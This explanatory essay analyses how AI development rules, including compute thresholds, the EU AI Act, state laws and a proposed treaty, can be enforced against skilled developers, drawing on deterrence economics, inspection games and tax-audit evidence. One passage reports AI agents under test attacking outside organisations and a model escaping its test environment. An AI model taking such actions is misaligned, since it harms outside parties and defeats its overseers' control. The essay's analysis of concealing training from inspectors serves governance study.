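# Enforcing AI development rules against highly skilled actors

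## The rules, the checks and the actors

Governments have begun to regulate how companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers have proposed treaties that would forbid part of that development. To enforce such rules, somebody has to check whether developers comply and penalize those who do not. Most enforcement systems deal with offenders who know the rule but know little about how the authority detects violations. Drivers who don't know where the speed cameras are have reason to slow down everywhere, but the engineer who installed the cameras could avoid being caught by slowing down only near them. Many people in AI development are in the engineer's position, because training a leading model takes largely the same skills as monitoring one. A rule that works against ordinary offenders may therefore not work against highly skilled actors, meaning people, companies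 or states with enough technical knowledge to understand a monitoring system and adapt to it.

### Why regulators count computation

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training is the process that sets them: computers run the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the weights, over and over. Running the finished model to answer a request (engineers call this inference) leaves the weights alone and takes a tiny fraction of the work per request. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the computing power that either activity uses. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common approximation is

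training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

Regulators could in principle target chips, data, algorithms or people. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips partly because a small number of firms and factories account for nearly all of the supply chain that an authority would need to follow. Leading models also need thousands of these chips, which are expensive and specialised. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, and regulators can express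 any stock of hardware in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same performance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Compute is an imperfect target because regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^24 in a little over two years. To hold capability constant, an authority would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and so monitor smaller and smaller collections of hardware held by more and more people. The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress can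 also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

### The rules as they stand

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also decide to place a smaller model in that class, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them for safety and let testers attack them to find faults.

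The European Commission had little power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

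In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. It mainly requires transparency and incident reporting, and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). New York followed with a similar law, and Illinois became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation (DLA Piper 2026). In Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

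Illinois is the only state to require a yearly audit of AI developers by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that preceded the signed version, limits the audit to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones). Legislators evidently saw that an auditor without such experts would have to depend on the developer. The audit tests whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and can make the audit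 easier to pass by committing to less.

The penalties differ far more than the thresholds do. A company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros or dollars faces a maximum penalty of 600 million euros under the European rules and one million dollars, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a first violation under the Illinois rules.

No federal statute sets a compute threshold. From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover developers above the same 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November 2026 one of the bill's two sponsors released an outline of a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force.

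None of these thresholds is a ban. A developer who crosses one takes on duties to report, test or submit to audit, and may then carry on training. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose works differently. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation whose staff hold that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents it. Their draft has two thresholds:

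- Above 10^24 FLOP, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and it would restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would erode the thresholds as described above. The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and experts differ widely on the danger that motivates it. The draft is still useful as a hard case for studying enforcement. Its ban begins at a hundredth of the Californian threshold, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. A missing report can still be filed late, but a dangerous model already exists once somebody has trained it, so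 the paper argues that the treaty would have to stop every actor, not just most of them.

### Three kinds of skilled actor

Expert individuals and small groups have skill but few other resources. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research that advances frontier AI. Some might break a rule for money, out of curiosity, or because they believe the rule is wrong. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they hardly matter to an enforcer because almost none could pay for the hardware. They begin to matter as the threshold falls, since a collection of chips at the treaty's 16-chip limit costs about as much as a house in an expensive city.

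A company has the skill, the money and usually the hardware already. Its motives are revenue and a lead over its rivals. It is also much the easiest of the three to punish, because a regulator can fine it or exclude it from the market, and its employees may talk. All the laws above were written with companies in mind. But a company may have more expertise than its regulator. Days before the European powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. A head count is a crude measure of skill, and the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of outside scientists. Still, regulators and auditors have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers.

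A state can give a project money, secrecy and the protection of its intelligence services, and it can decline to enforce its own law against itself. The Illinois bill's definition of a "person" covers individuals, corporations and nongovernmental bodies, but not governments. States act out of concern for their security, including the fear that a rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that under a treaty, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any international agreement and design for that case, while noting that many of the same mechanisms would work for companies under domestic law.

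These categories overlap. An expert may work inside a company, and a company may work for a state, openly or secretly. Scher and Thiergart expect major future AI projects to involve governments.

### Detection, proof and deterrence

An authority detects a violation when it obtains good reason to believe that one has taken place. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want detection to be early, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that a violation would very likely be detected.

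An enforcer must also prove the violation, and what that requires depends on who must be convinced. Before the European Commission can fine a provider, it has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, communicate its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A technically strong provider can contest what the evidence means at each stage. However, the Act makes misleading answers to a request for information, and refusal of access to the model, grounds for a fine in themselves, so the Commission may be able to punish concealment without proving what the provider concealed.

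Events in 2026 showed that detecting an incident can fall well short of proving a violation. AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The incidents were public knowledge and the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, but it was unclear whether the Act applied. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts hold that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act would regulate the sale of models more than their development, and it would largely exclude a developer who trained a model and kept it in-house.

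There is usually no court to rule on disputes between states, so a government that detects a violation must persuade other governments, sometimes without revealing how it knows. A state may also break a treaty openly, in which case detecting the violation is easy but achieves nothing. Scher and colleagues note that their own methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which the coalition would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions and, as a last resort, direct disruption of the project.

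Deterrence is the effect of enforcement on actors who have not yet broken a rule. It works when an actor who would otherwise gain from a violation expects to lose by it. That expectation depends on the chance of detection, the chance of proof and the size of the consequence, so an authority with excellent detectors can still deter nobody if it is unlikely to prove violations or the consequences are too small.

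### Declared and undeclared facilities

In verification, an outside party checks that declarations of activity are accurate and that no prohibited activity is hidden. Wasil and colleagues divide the violations it must catch into unauthorised training runs in data centres the authority knows about and data centres it does not know about. Scher and Thiergart divide the work in nearly the same way, into checking what known hardware is doing and locating unknown hardware.

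At a declared facility, the operator has reported the site and its chips, and the inspector's problem is one of accounting. Suppose a site has N chips, each of which performs r operations per second, over a period of T seconds. Its total capacity is N × r × T. If the inspector can confirm that lawful work used up V operations, then at most

N × r × T − V

operations could have gone into a prohibited run. Take 1,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, for 30 days. The capacity is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Against the European threshold of 10^25, that month needs no checking at all, because the site could not have reached the threshold. Under the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24, the inspector would have to confirm more than 60% of the chips' time. The unconfirmed remainders also add up from month to month and from site to site, so a real inspector would need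 to do considerably better than that. Confirming what chips did, against an operator who knows what the inspector measures, is where technical skill counts most, and it is the reason for proposals to stack several layers of verification.

These calculations are valid only if N is right. An undeclared facility, meaning a site with regulated hardware or activity that nobody reported to the authority, appears in no operator's accounts. Hiding one depends less on understanding the chips than on buying them, powering them and keeping the staff quiet, and states have more practice at this than machine-learning experts do. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and because several sites can increasingly work together as one. Scher and colleagues add that tracking new chips is not enough. The danger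 comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, and many left the factory before anyone kept count, so their treaty would begin with a search for existing chips.

The laws in force do not provide for such a search. They rely mainly on what developers publish, file or hand over on request. Under the Illinois bill, a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement owes $1,000 for each day of delay, but the state can impose this penalty only if it knows the developer exists.

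## Why skill weakens deterrence: penalties, concealment and inspection

Skill weakens deterrence mainly by making violations harder to detect and prove. An authority may try to compensate by raising the penalty. How well that works depends on how much offenders spend on concealment, how inspectors respond, and whether the authority has to stop most violations or all of them.

### The expected penalty

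The standard economic model treats an offence as an ordinary choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an offence brings a gain G, the penalty is F, and the authority catches and convicts the offender with probability p, then

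expected utility = p × U(G − F) + (1 − p) × U(G),

where U converts money into value to the offender. For an offender who cares only about the average amount of money, this reduces to G − pF. Such an actor complies when

p × F > G.

Suppose a company can gain $100 million by breaking a rule, and the penalty is $300 million. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.5, the expected penalty is $150 million and the company complies. If p is 0.1, the expected penalty is $30 million and the company breaks the rule. To deter it at that probability, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. This assumes that the company keeps its gain even when caught. If the authority also confiscates the gain, the penalty only has to exceed $900 million. Without confiscation, a penalty smaller than the gain would not deter the company even if detection were certain, so the $1 million maximum for a first violation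 under the American state laws could not deter it by itself.

Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so it depends on proof as well as detection. An authority that detects half of all violations but can prove only a fifth of those has a p of 0.1. A technically strong company can therefore lower p by making violations harder to prove in court, as well as harder to detect in the data centre.

Becker concluded from the model that if offenders respond only to the product of p and F, the cheapest policy is to catch few of them and fine those few heavily. This is because police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Highly skilled actors are a problem for this policy because it starts from a low p. A $1.2 billion penalty with a p of 0.1 would deter the company above, but not a rival skilled enough to halve its own p. Becker acknowledged that p varies with a person's intelligence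 and education, among other things, but for simplicity he used the average, which leaves skilled offenders out of the analysis.

In Becker's model, a percentage change in the detection probability, p, has a larger effect than the same percentage change in the penalty, F, on offenders who like risk, and a smaller effect on those who dislike it. Becker cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that p had the larger effect. If AI developers resembled those offenders, doubling the penalty would not fully make up for halving the detection probability. But the managers of a large company might well dislike risk, in which case a small chance of ruin would deter them more than the product of p and F suggests.

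### Paying for concealment

Becker's model treats the chance of being caught, p, as outside the offender's control, but real offenders work to lower it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that legal theory had mostly ignored this. Spending on concealment is worth more when the penalty is larger. In his example, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to someone facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine doubles. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, had already shown that such spending means the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

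Let e be the money spent on detection avoidance and p(e) the detection probability that remains. A rational violator chooses e to make the total cost of the violation as small as possible, and complies only if even that smallest cost exceeds the gain:

G < minimum over e of [ e + p(e) × F ].

Sanchirico calls the right-hand side the effective sanction. Skill changes the function p(e), because an expert reduces p more with each dollar spent.

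To see how much this can matter, suppose that p starts at 0.5 and the penalty is again $300 million. An ordinary offender has to spend $100 million to halve the detection probability, and a skilled one $10 million. Each further halving costs the same again. These prices are invented, but the arithmetic that follows from them is instructive:

| | Ordinary offender | Skilled offender |
|---|---|---|
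| Best spending on concealment | $6 million | $34 million |
| Detection probability that remains | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Expected penalty | $144 million | $14 million |
| Effective sanction | $150 million | $48 million |

If an offender would gain $100 million by breaking the rule, the ordinary offender complies and the skilled one does not. If the authority doubles the penalty to $600 million, the skilled offender spends another $10 million to halve the detection probability again. The expected penalty stays the same, so the effective sanction rises only to $58 million. Deterring the skilled offender would take a penalty of about $11 billion, compared with $200 million for the ordinary one.

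Higher penalties still help. They never lower the effective sanction, and Sanchirico's analysis implies that a small increase in the penalty raises the effective sanction by p times that increase. In the example, an extra dollar of penalty adds 48 cents to the effective sanction for the ordinary offender and 5 cents for the skilled one.

The $11 billion figure also depends on the assumption that a skilled offender can keep halving the probability of detection forever. Large projects probably leave some traces that no amount of money can remove. If p could not fall below 0.1, the skilled offender would spend $23 million to reach that floor, and a penalty of about $770 million would be enough to deter them. Putting a floor under the detection probability can thus deter as much as a fourteenfold increase in the penalty. This is the main reason so much of the debate on AI enforcement concerns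 physical evidence, such as chips and electricity, rather than the size of fines.

Regulators can also punish the concealment itself, as the European rules do by fining developers for misleading answers. Sanchirico accepts that this raises the cost of the underlying violation but sees two limits. Punishing a cover-up gives those who still attempt one a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. The effective sanction also can't exceed the penalty for the original violation, because a violator can always conceal nothing and accept that penalty. A heavy fine for obstruction therefore adds little if the fine for the violation is small.

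Making concealment more expensive is not enough, since violators may respond by spending more. Sanchirico would rather have the authority reduce what each additional dollar spent on concealment achieves, and he looks for ways to do so in the limits of memory and cooperation. An invented story has to stay consistent under questions that its author did not foresee. A plan to destroy documents fails if one employee has secretly kept copies to trade for leniency.

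Skill also makes it harder to reward violators for reporting themselves. The economist Robert Innes proposed charging self-reporters slightly less than the effective sanction they would face if they kept silent, so that they have no reason to hide anything. Sanchirico objects that the authority cannot tell how good each violator is at concealment. In the example above, it would have to charge the skilled offender less than $48 million. If it offered everyone the same price, the ordinary offender could break the rule, report itself and keep $52 million of its gain. Violators may also confess to small offences to distract from large ones. Sanchirico suggests this as one explanation for why the violations companies disclosed under a US Environmental Protection Agency programme were disproportionately minor.

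### When the inspector also chooses

So far, we have treated the authority as little more than a probability. A real inspector has a limited budget and decides where to look partly by guessing what others will do. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, when governments wanted to know how to verify disarmament. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who verifies that another party is meeting a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that gets the other party to comply, given that it would plan any violation strategically. Later applications include auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

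In a simple version, a developer decides whether to violate a rule while an inspector decides whether to visit. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The violation is worth $100 million to the developer, and the penalty is $300 million if the inspector comes. A visit costs the inspector $2 million, and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the inspector's agency. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always came, the developer would comply and the visits would be a waste of money. If the inspector therefore stopped coming, the developer would start to violate. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, is one in which both act at random with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

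- inspection probability = gain ÷ penalty = 100/300, or one in three
- violation probability = cost of a visit ÷ value of a catch = 2/20, or one in ten

The penalty does not appear in the second line, so if legislators double it to $600 million, the inspector comes only one time in six and the developer still violates one time in ten. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applies this kind of reasoning to criminals and police and reaches the conclusion in its title. Tougher penalties make offending less attractive, so the police enforce less, which restores the offender's original incentive.

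But skill does affect the violation rate. If a visit uncovers a skilled developer's violation only half the time, it is worth half as much to the inspector, who will visit only if violations are twice as common. The equilibrium violation rate therefore rises from one in ten to one in five. If a visit succeeds less than a third of the time, even constant inspection leaves the expected penalty below the $100 million gain, and the developer always violates. So in this game, raising a penalty that already exceeds the gain can offset a developer's skill only if the developer is so skilled that constant inspection would otherwise fail to deter.

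Tsebelis's result depends on several assumptions. The penalty must be large enough to deter a developer who expects an inspection, or the developer will always violate the rules. The inspector must gain nothing from a larger penalty, so an agency that kept the fines would behave differently. Both sides must adjust fully to each other, and the inspector must be unable to commit to a fixed rate of inspections. Spengler (2012) confirms that the game has only one equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Spengler explains that Becker reached the opposite conclusion about penalties because he took the probability of detection as given, whereas Tsebelis had a second player choose it.

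Researchers disagree about this result. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reports that it holds in two more complicated games, one where both sides lack information about each other and one with more strategies, but acknowledges that rival models reach different conclusions. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies, mainly from the United Kingdom, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. In an earlier version of the paper, harsher punishment was a less certain way to reduce offending than incentives for people who keep the law. None of this work concerns AI developers, but the lesson for AI rules is probably that a legislature that raises fines should not assume inspections will continue at the old rate.

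An inspector does much better if she can make a credible promise. In the example, binding herself to visit slightly more than one time in three makes compliance the developer's best choice every time. Higher penalties also become useful again, because they reduce how often she has to promise to visit. Von Stengel (2014) studied a longer game in which the inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. According to a seminar summary by von Stengel, an inspector who commits to a strategy can induce legal behaviour there too, but only while inspections remain. A developer who knows that none are left can violate safely. Treaties that grant a fixed quota of inspections per year may face this problem. A fixed legal duty to inspect would help only if the authority also had the staff to carry it out.

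### Deterring most actors and stopping every actor

A moderate violation rate is acceptable for many rules. A state can function, for example, without collecting all the tax it is owed. But the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to stop every actor.

A model of an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI illustrates the difference. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race openly. The penalty for a detected violation is that the other country restarts its own programme and the race resumes. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating is no better than compliance when

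p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5,

which gives a p of about 0.32. A roughly one-in-three chance of detection is therefore enough to deter. Yet if a country tried anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides two of the values behind them.

In his model, if findings arrive at an average rate of m per month and the other country has w months in which a response would still help, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw). With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires an m of about 0.03. Holding a cheater's chance of success down to 5% would require an m of about 0.25, which is eight times as much monitoring and more than four times the most that either country would be willing to pay for in his example. The window also shrinks during the pause, because both sides keep acquiring compute, which a cheater can use to catch up faster.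 After 24 months the window is 5.74 months, and the monitoring that gave a 32% chance of timely detection at the start gives only 17%.

With more actors, the task becomes harder still. Suppose that 20 actors each try to train a prohibited model, and the authority stops each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

To stop all 20 actors with a probability of 0.95, an enforcer would need a success rate of about 0.997 against each. With 1,000 actors, the required rate is about 0.99995. As the compute threshold falls, the enforcer therefore has more actors to monitor and needs a higher success rate against each of them.

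The 0.36 figure assumes that the authority's chances of stopping each actor are independent. If all 20 actors depend on the same gap in the monitoring system, the authority will tend to stop all of them or none, so the chance of a perfect record is higher, but a failure would be much worse. The figure also assumes that every actor tries. If deterrence or a lack of interest means that each actor has only a one-in-ten chance of trying, the probability that nobody gets through rises to 0.90, and a chance of about 0.974 of stopping each attempt is enough to raise it to 0.95. Even imperfect deterrence therefore helps an authority that has to stop everybody, because it reduces the number of attempts that its detectors have to catch.

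The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defines a vulnerable world, roughly, as one in which there is some level of technological development at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default. The default is what he calls the semi-anarchic condition: states have a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. If a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, then among enough people with enough different motives somebody will use it. The Next Web (2019) listed the four possible responses in the paper:

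- restrict technological development
- make sure there is no large population of actors with the usual human range of motives
- establish extremely effective preventive policing
- establish effective global governance

Bostrom thinks a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require much more preventive policing and global governance. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is. He also told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It identifies what general protection would require, and a reader may conclude that the protection isn't worth those measures. A totalitarian government could use police powers on that scale, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.

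*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it is not clear that technological development must continue. The point about motives weakens the calculation for 20 actors, as the one-in-ten example shows. It applies less to AI than to, say, a homemade bomb, because a developer could cause harm without wanting to. Somebody who trains a prohibited model may believe that it is safe and expect to profit from it, and many people want to profit. The essay's other point is closer to what Scher and colleagues propose, since their treaty would restrict the development of the technology itself, but that restriction would also need enforcement.

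### Why skilled actors may still comply

Skilled people usually have good legal alternatives to offending. In Becker's model, a higher legal income makes offending less attractive, and a prison sentence costs more for people who could earn more outside. Five years in prison would cost an AI researcher earning $1 million a year $5 million in lost pay, compared with $250,000 for somebody earning $50,000. High pay only strengthens deterrence if the penalty reaches the individual, since a fine on the employer may leave the researcher's career intact. The threat of lost income also does little to deter people who break the rule on principle or whose government protects them.

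A frontier training run also takes more than one expert. Each participant in a concealed project is a possible witness, and Sanchirico regards such conspiracies as fragile because any member may gain by making a separate deal with the prosecutor. If 50 people know about a project and each has an independent 2% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 64%. That figure would be too high if participants shared a loyalty or feared the same security service, because their choices would not be independent. Rewards for whistleblowers could raise the chance of exposure. Secrecy also makes a team less productive. According to Sanchirico, people who avoid written records forget details, misunderstand each other and have to redo work. These problems grow with the size of the project, so they help enforce a high compute threshold more than a low one.

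Time works against a hidden project as well. A detection probability of 20% a year sounds low, but over five years it gives

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

A violator who needs five years of secrecy should therefore expect to fail. However, some projects may be persistently hard to find. If half of all projects were undetectable and the authority found the other half at a rate of 40% a year, it would still find 20% of all projects in the first year, but only 46% within five years. The length of the violation also matters. A secret data centre has to stay hidden for as long as it operates, whereas a three-month training run has only about a 5% chance of being detected while it is under way, at the same 20% annual rate. Detection after the run ends can only lead to punishment.

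Imperfect checks can stop what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an opponent who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay undiscovered. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for protocols that let parties who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had traditionally assumed either that dishonest parties follow the protocol or that they may deviate from it in any way. Against a covert adversary, a protocol only has to guarantee that honest parties catch any cheater with at least some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. Nargis and Hasan note in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* that such protocols are significantly more efficient than those that protect against opponents who will cheat even if they are likely to be caught.

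An AI inspector may be able to make the same saving. If most developers are covert adversaries, random checks on a fraction of their computing could deter them with much less effort than checking everything. Evidence that convinces outsiders strengthens the effect. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes a protocol in which an honest party that detects cheating also receives a certificate that it can show to a judge and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper's view is that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would then make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. This is a judgment about human behaviour, not a mathematical result, but it agrees with Becker's formula, in which a larger expected loss makes up for a smaller p.

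In cryptography, the deterrence factor, which is the minimum probability of catching a cheater, is mathematically guaranteed however clever the cheater is. The analogy to AI enforcement is limited because a data-centre inspector can only estimate this probability, and the estimate may be based on tests against less capable opponents. A highly skilled actor who finds a gap in the monitoring knows that the true probability of detection is lower than the official estimate, and uses the true one when deciding whether to break the rules.

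Some actors are not covert adversaries. Punishment does not deter those who are indifferent to it, such as a fanatic or a government already under every available sanction. It may also fail to deter an actor who expects success to put them out of reach, for example because the finished system would give a state a decisive military advantage. For such an actor, F is close to zero if the project succeeds, and no detection probability short of certainty makes p × F large. Detection is useful against either kind of actor only if it comes early enough for the authority to physically stop the project.

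## Evidence from skilled offenders in crime, tax and car emissions

The models above assume that skill lowers the chance of getting caught. This is plausible but hard to check, because police and court records mostly contain people who were caught. Suppose a city has 1,000 ordinary offenders and 100 skilled ones, and the police catch half of the ordinary offenders and a tenth of the skilled ones. Their files will contain 500 ordinary offenders and 10 skilled ones. The files would look the same if the city had only 20 skilled offenders and the police caught half of them. To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs a count of offenders that does not come from the police.

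### Intelligence and arrest

Criminologists have tried to get such a count by asking people in confidence what they have done. Low IQ is a well-established correlate of crime, as Oleson (2016) notes in *Criminal Genius*, and the book's publisher puts the gap between offenders and non-offenders at 8 to 10 IQ points. According to the differential detection hypothesis, this gap is at least partly an illusion, because the police are less likely to catch intelligent offenders, and studies of known offenders leave out those who aren't caught.

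Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested the hypothesis that intelligence helps delinquents avoid the police. They studied 13-year-olds in the Dunedin Study, which follows people born in one New Zealand city, and compared children whom the police knew to be delinquent with children who had no police record but admitted to a similar amount and seriousness of delinquency. If the hypothesis were right, the second group should have had higher IQs, but the two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored significantly lower than children who were not delinquent. Later research on 13-year-old boys also found that the link between low IQ and delinquency was real and persisted after controlling for race, class and the boys' effort on the test.

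The Dunedin study is a good reason to doubt that clever people generally get away with crime, but it provides little evidence about experts who understand the particular system monitoring them. It failed to find a significant difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Brighter delinquents may also have hidden more from the researchers, in which case the study would have missed the children it was looking for. Above all, a 13-year-old with a high IQ has no special knowledge of how the police work.

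Oleson asked 465 adults with an average IQ of 148.7 whether they had committed any of 72 offences, and interviewed 44 people in more depth. He compared the survey answers with those of 756 controls, whose average IQ of 115.4 was also well above the population average. Oleson and Chappell report in *Self-reported violent offending among subjects with genius-level IQ scores* that the high-IQ group admitted to higher rates of eight violent offences, ranging from carrying a concealed weapon to homicide, than the controls did. These answers suggest that high intelligence does not make people law-abiding, but they do not by themselves show that highly intelligent offenders are arrested less often.

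The sample was also unusual. Quartz reported that most of the high-IQ group came from one private high-IQ society, whose members may differ from other intelligent people, and that Oleson considers his results preliminary. Many of the offenders he interviewed thought it legitimate to follow their own moral judgement instead of the law. An AI researcher who felt that way about a compute threshold would be hard to deter with a fine, regardless of their skill at avoiding detection.

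### What tax audits miss

Tax offers a better test because one authority inspects everybody and some of the evasion it misses is later discovered in other ways. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses these later discoveries to check the random audits of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where two of the paper's five authors work. The paper counts all under-reporting as evasion, including honest mistakes and some claims that a taxpayer might defend as legal, so its figures do not measure crime.

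The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax people evade. For the tax years 2006 to 2013, the sample contained 105,167 people, 12,003 of them in the top 1% by income. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of all income. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%, though these rates count only the evasion that auditors detected.

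The IRS also audits people it suspects of evasion. Each year, these targeted audits covered 17% of the top 0.01% and found $967 million in additional tax. Even if the other 83% had evaded nothing, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, whereas the random audits implied less than 0.05%. The group is so small that this difference may not be statistically significant. But the 1.2% is a minimum, and the researchers calculate that if the targeted audits caught no more than half of the group's evasion, chance could not explain the gap.

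Their second comparison used hidden bank accounts. In 2008, the US government began a campaign against offshore evasion that forced foreign banks to hand over records and let taxpayers avoid prosecution by confessing. By chance, some of those who confessed had already been through a random audit. Auditors had examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 of them and flagged fewer than five, a detection rate of about 4% at most. This comparison has a similar problem to police records, because anyone the auditors had caught earlier would have had nothing left to confess. The authors therefore also looked at the whole random sample. Auditors had found undeclared accounts much less often than the later disclosures implied they should have, since nearly 7% of the top 0.01% went on to disclose one.

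The audits also missed under-reporting by private businesses whose owners pay the tax on their profits. The highest earners get about 45% of their reported income through such firms. Auditors checking an owner's tax return usually accepted the firm's figures, and found only 4.6% of this business income unreported. They found 36.7% unreported for sole proprietors, whose books they did examine. When the IRS directly audited a random sample of 4,515 firms of one such type, it found 19.5% of their net income unreported.

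The IRS audited the richest taxpayers far more often than most people, but a standard audit couldn't detect what they were hiding. More audits of the same kind would have done little about this and could even have made it worse. In the paper's model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost for a concealment strategy that lowers the chance of detection. If that cost is $100,000, it would take 10% of an income of $1 million but only 0.1% of an income of $100 million. Frequent audits give rich people a further reason to pay it, as long as the audits can't detect the strategy. Taxpayers don't need to be experts to hide assets this way if they have enough money to hire experts. In at least 78% of the 178 prosecuted offshore cases that the paper reviewed, a company, trust or similar structure stood between the owner and the assets.

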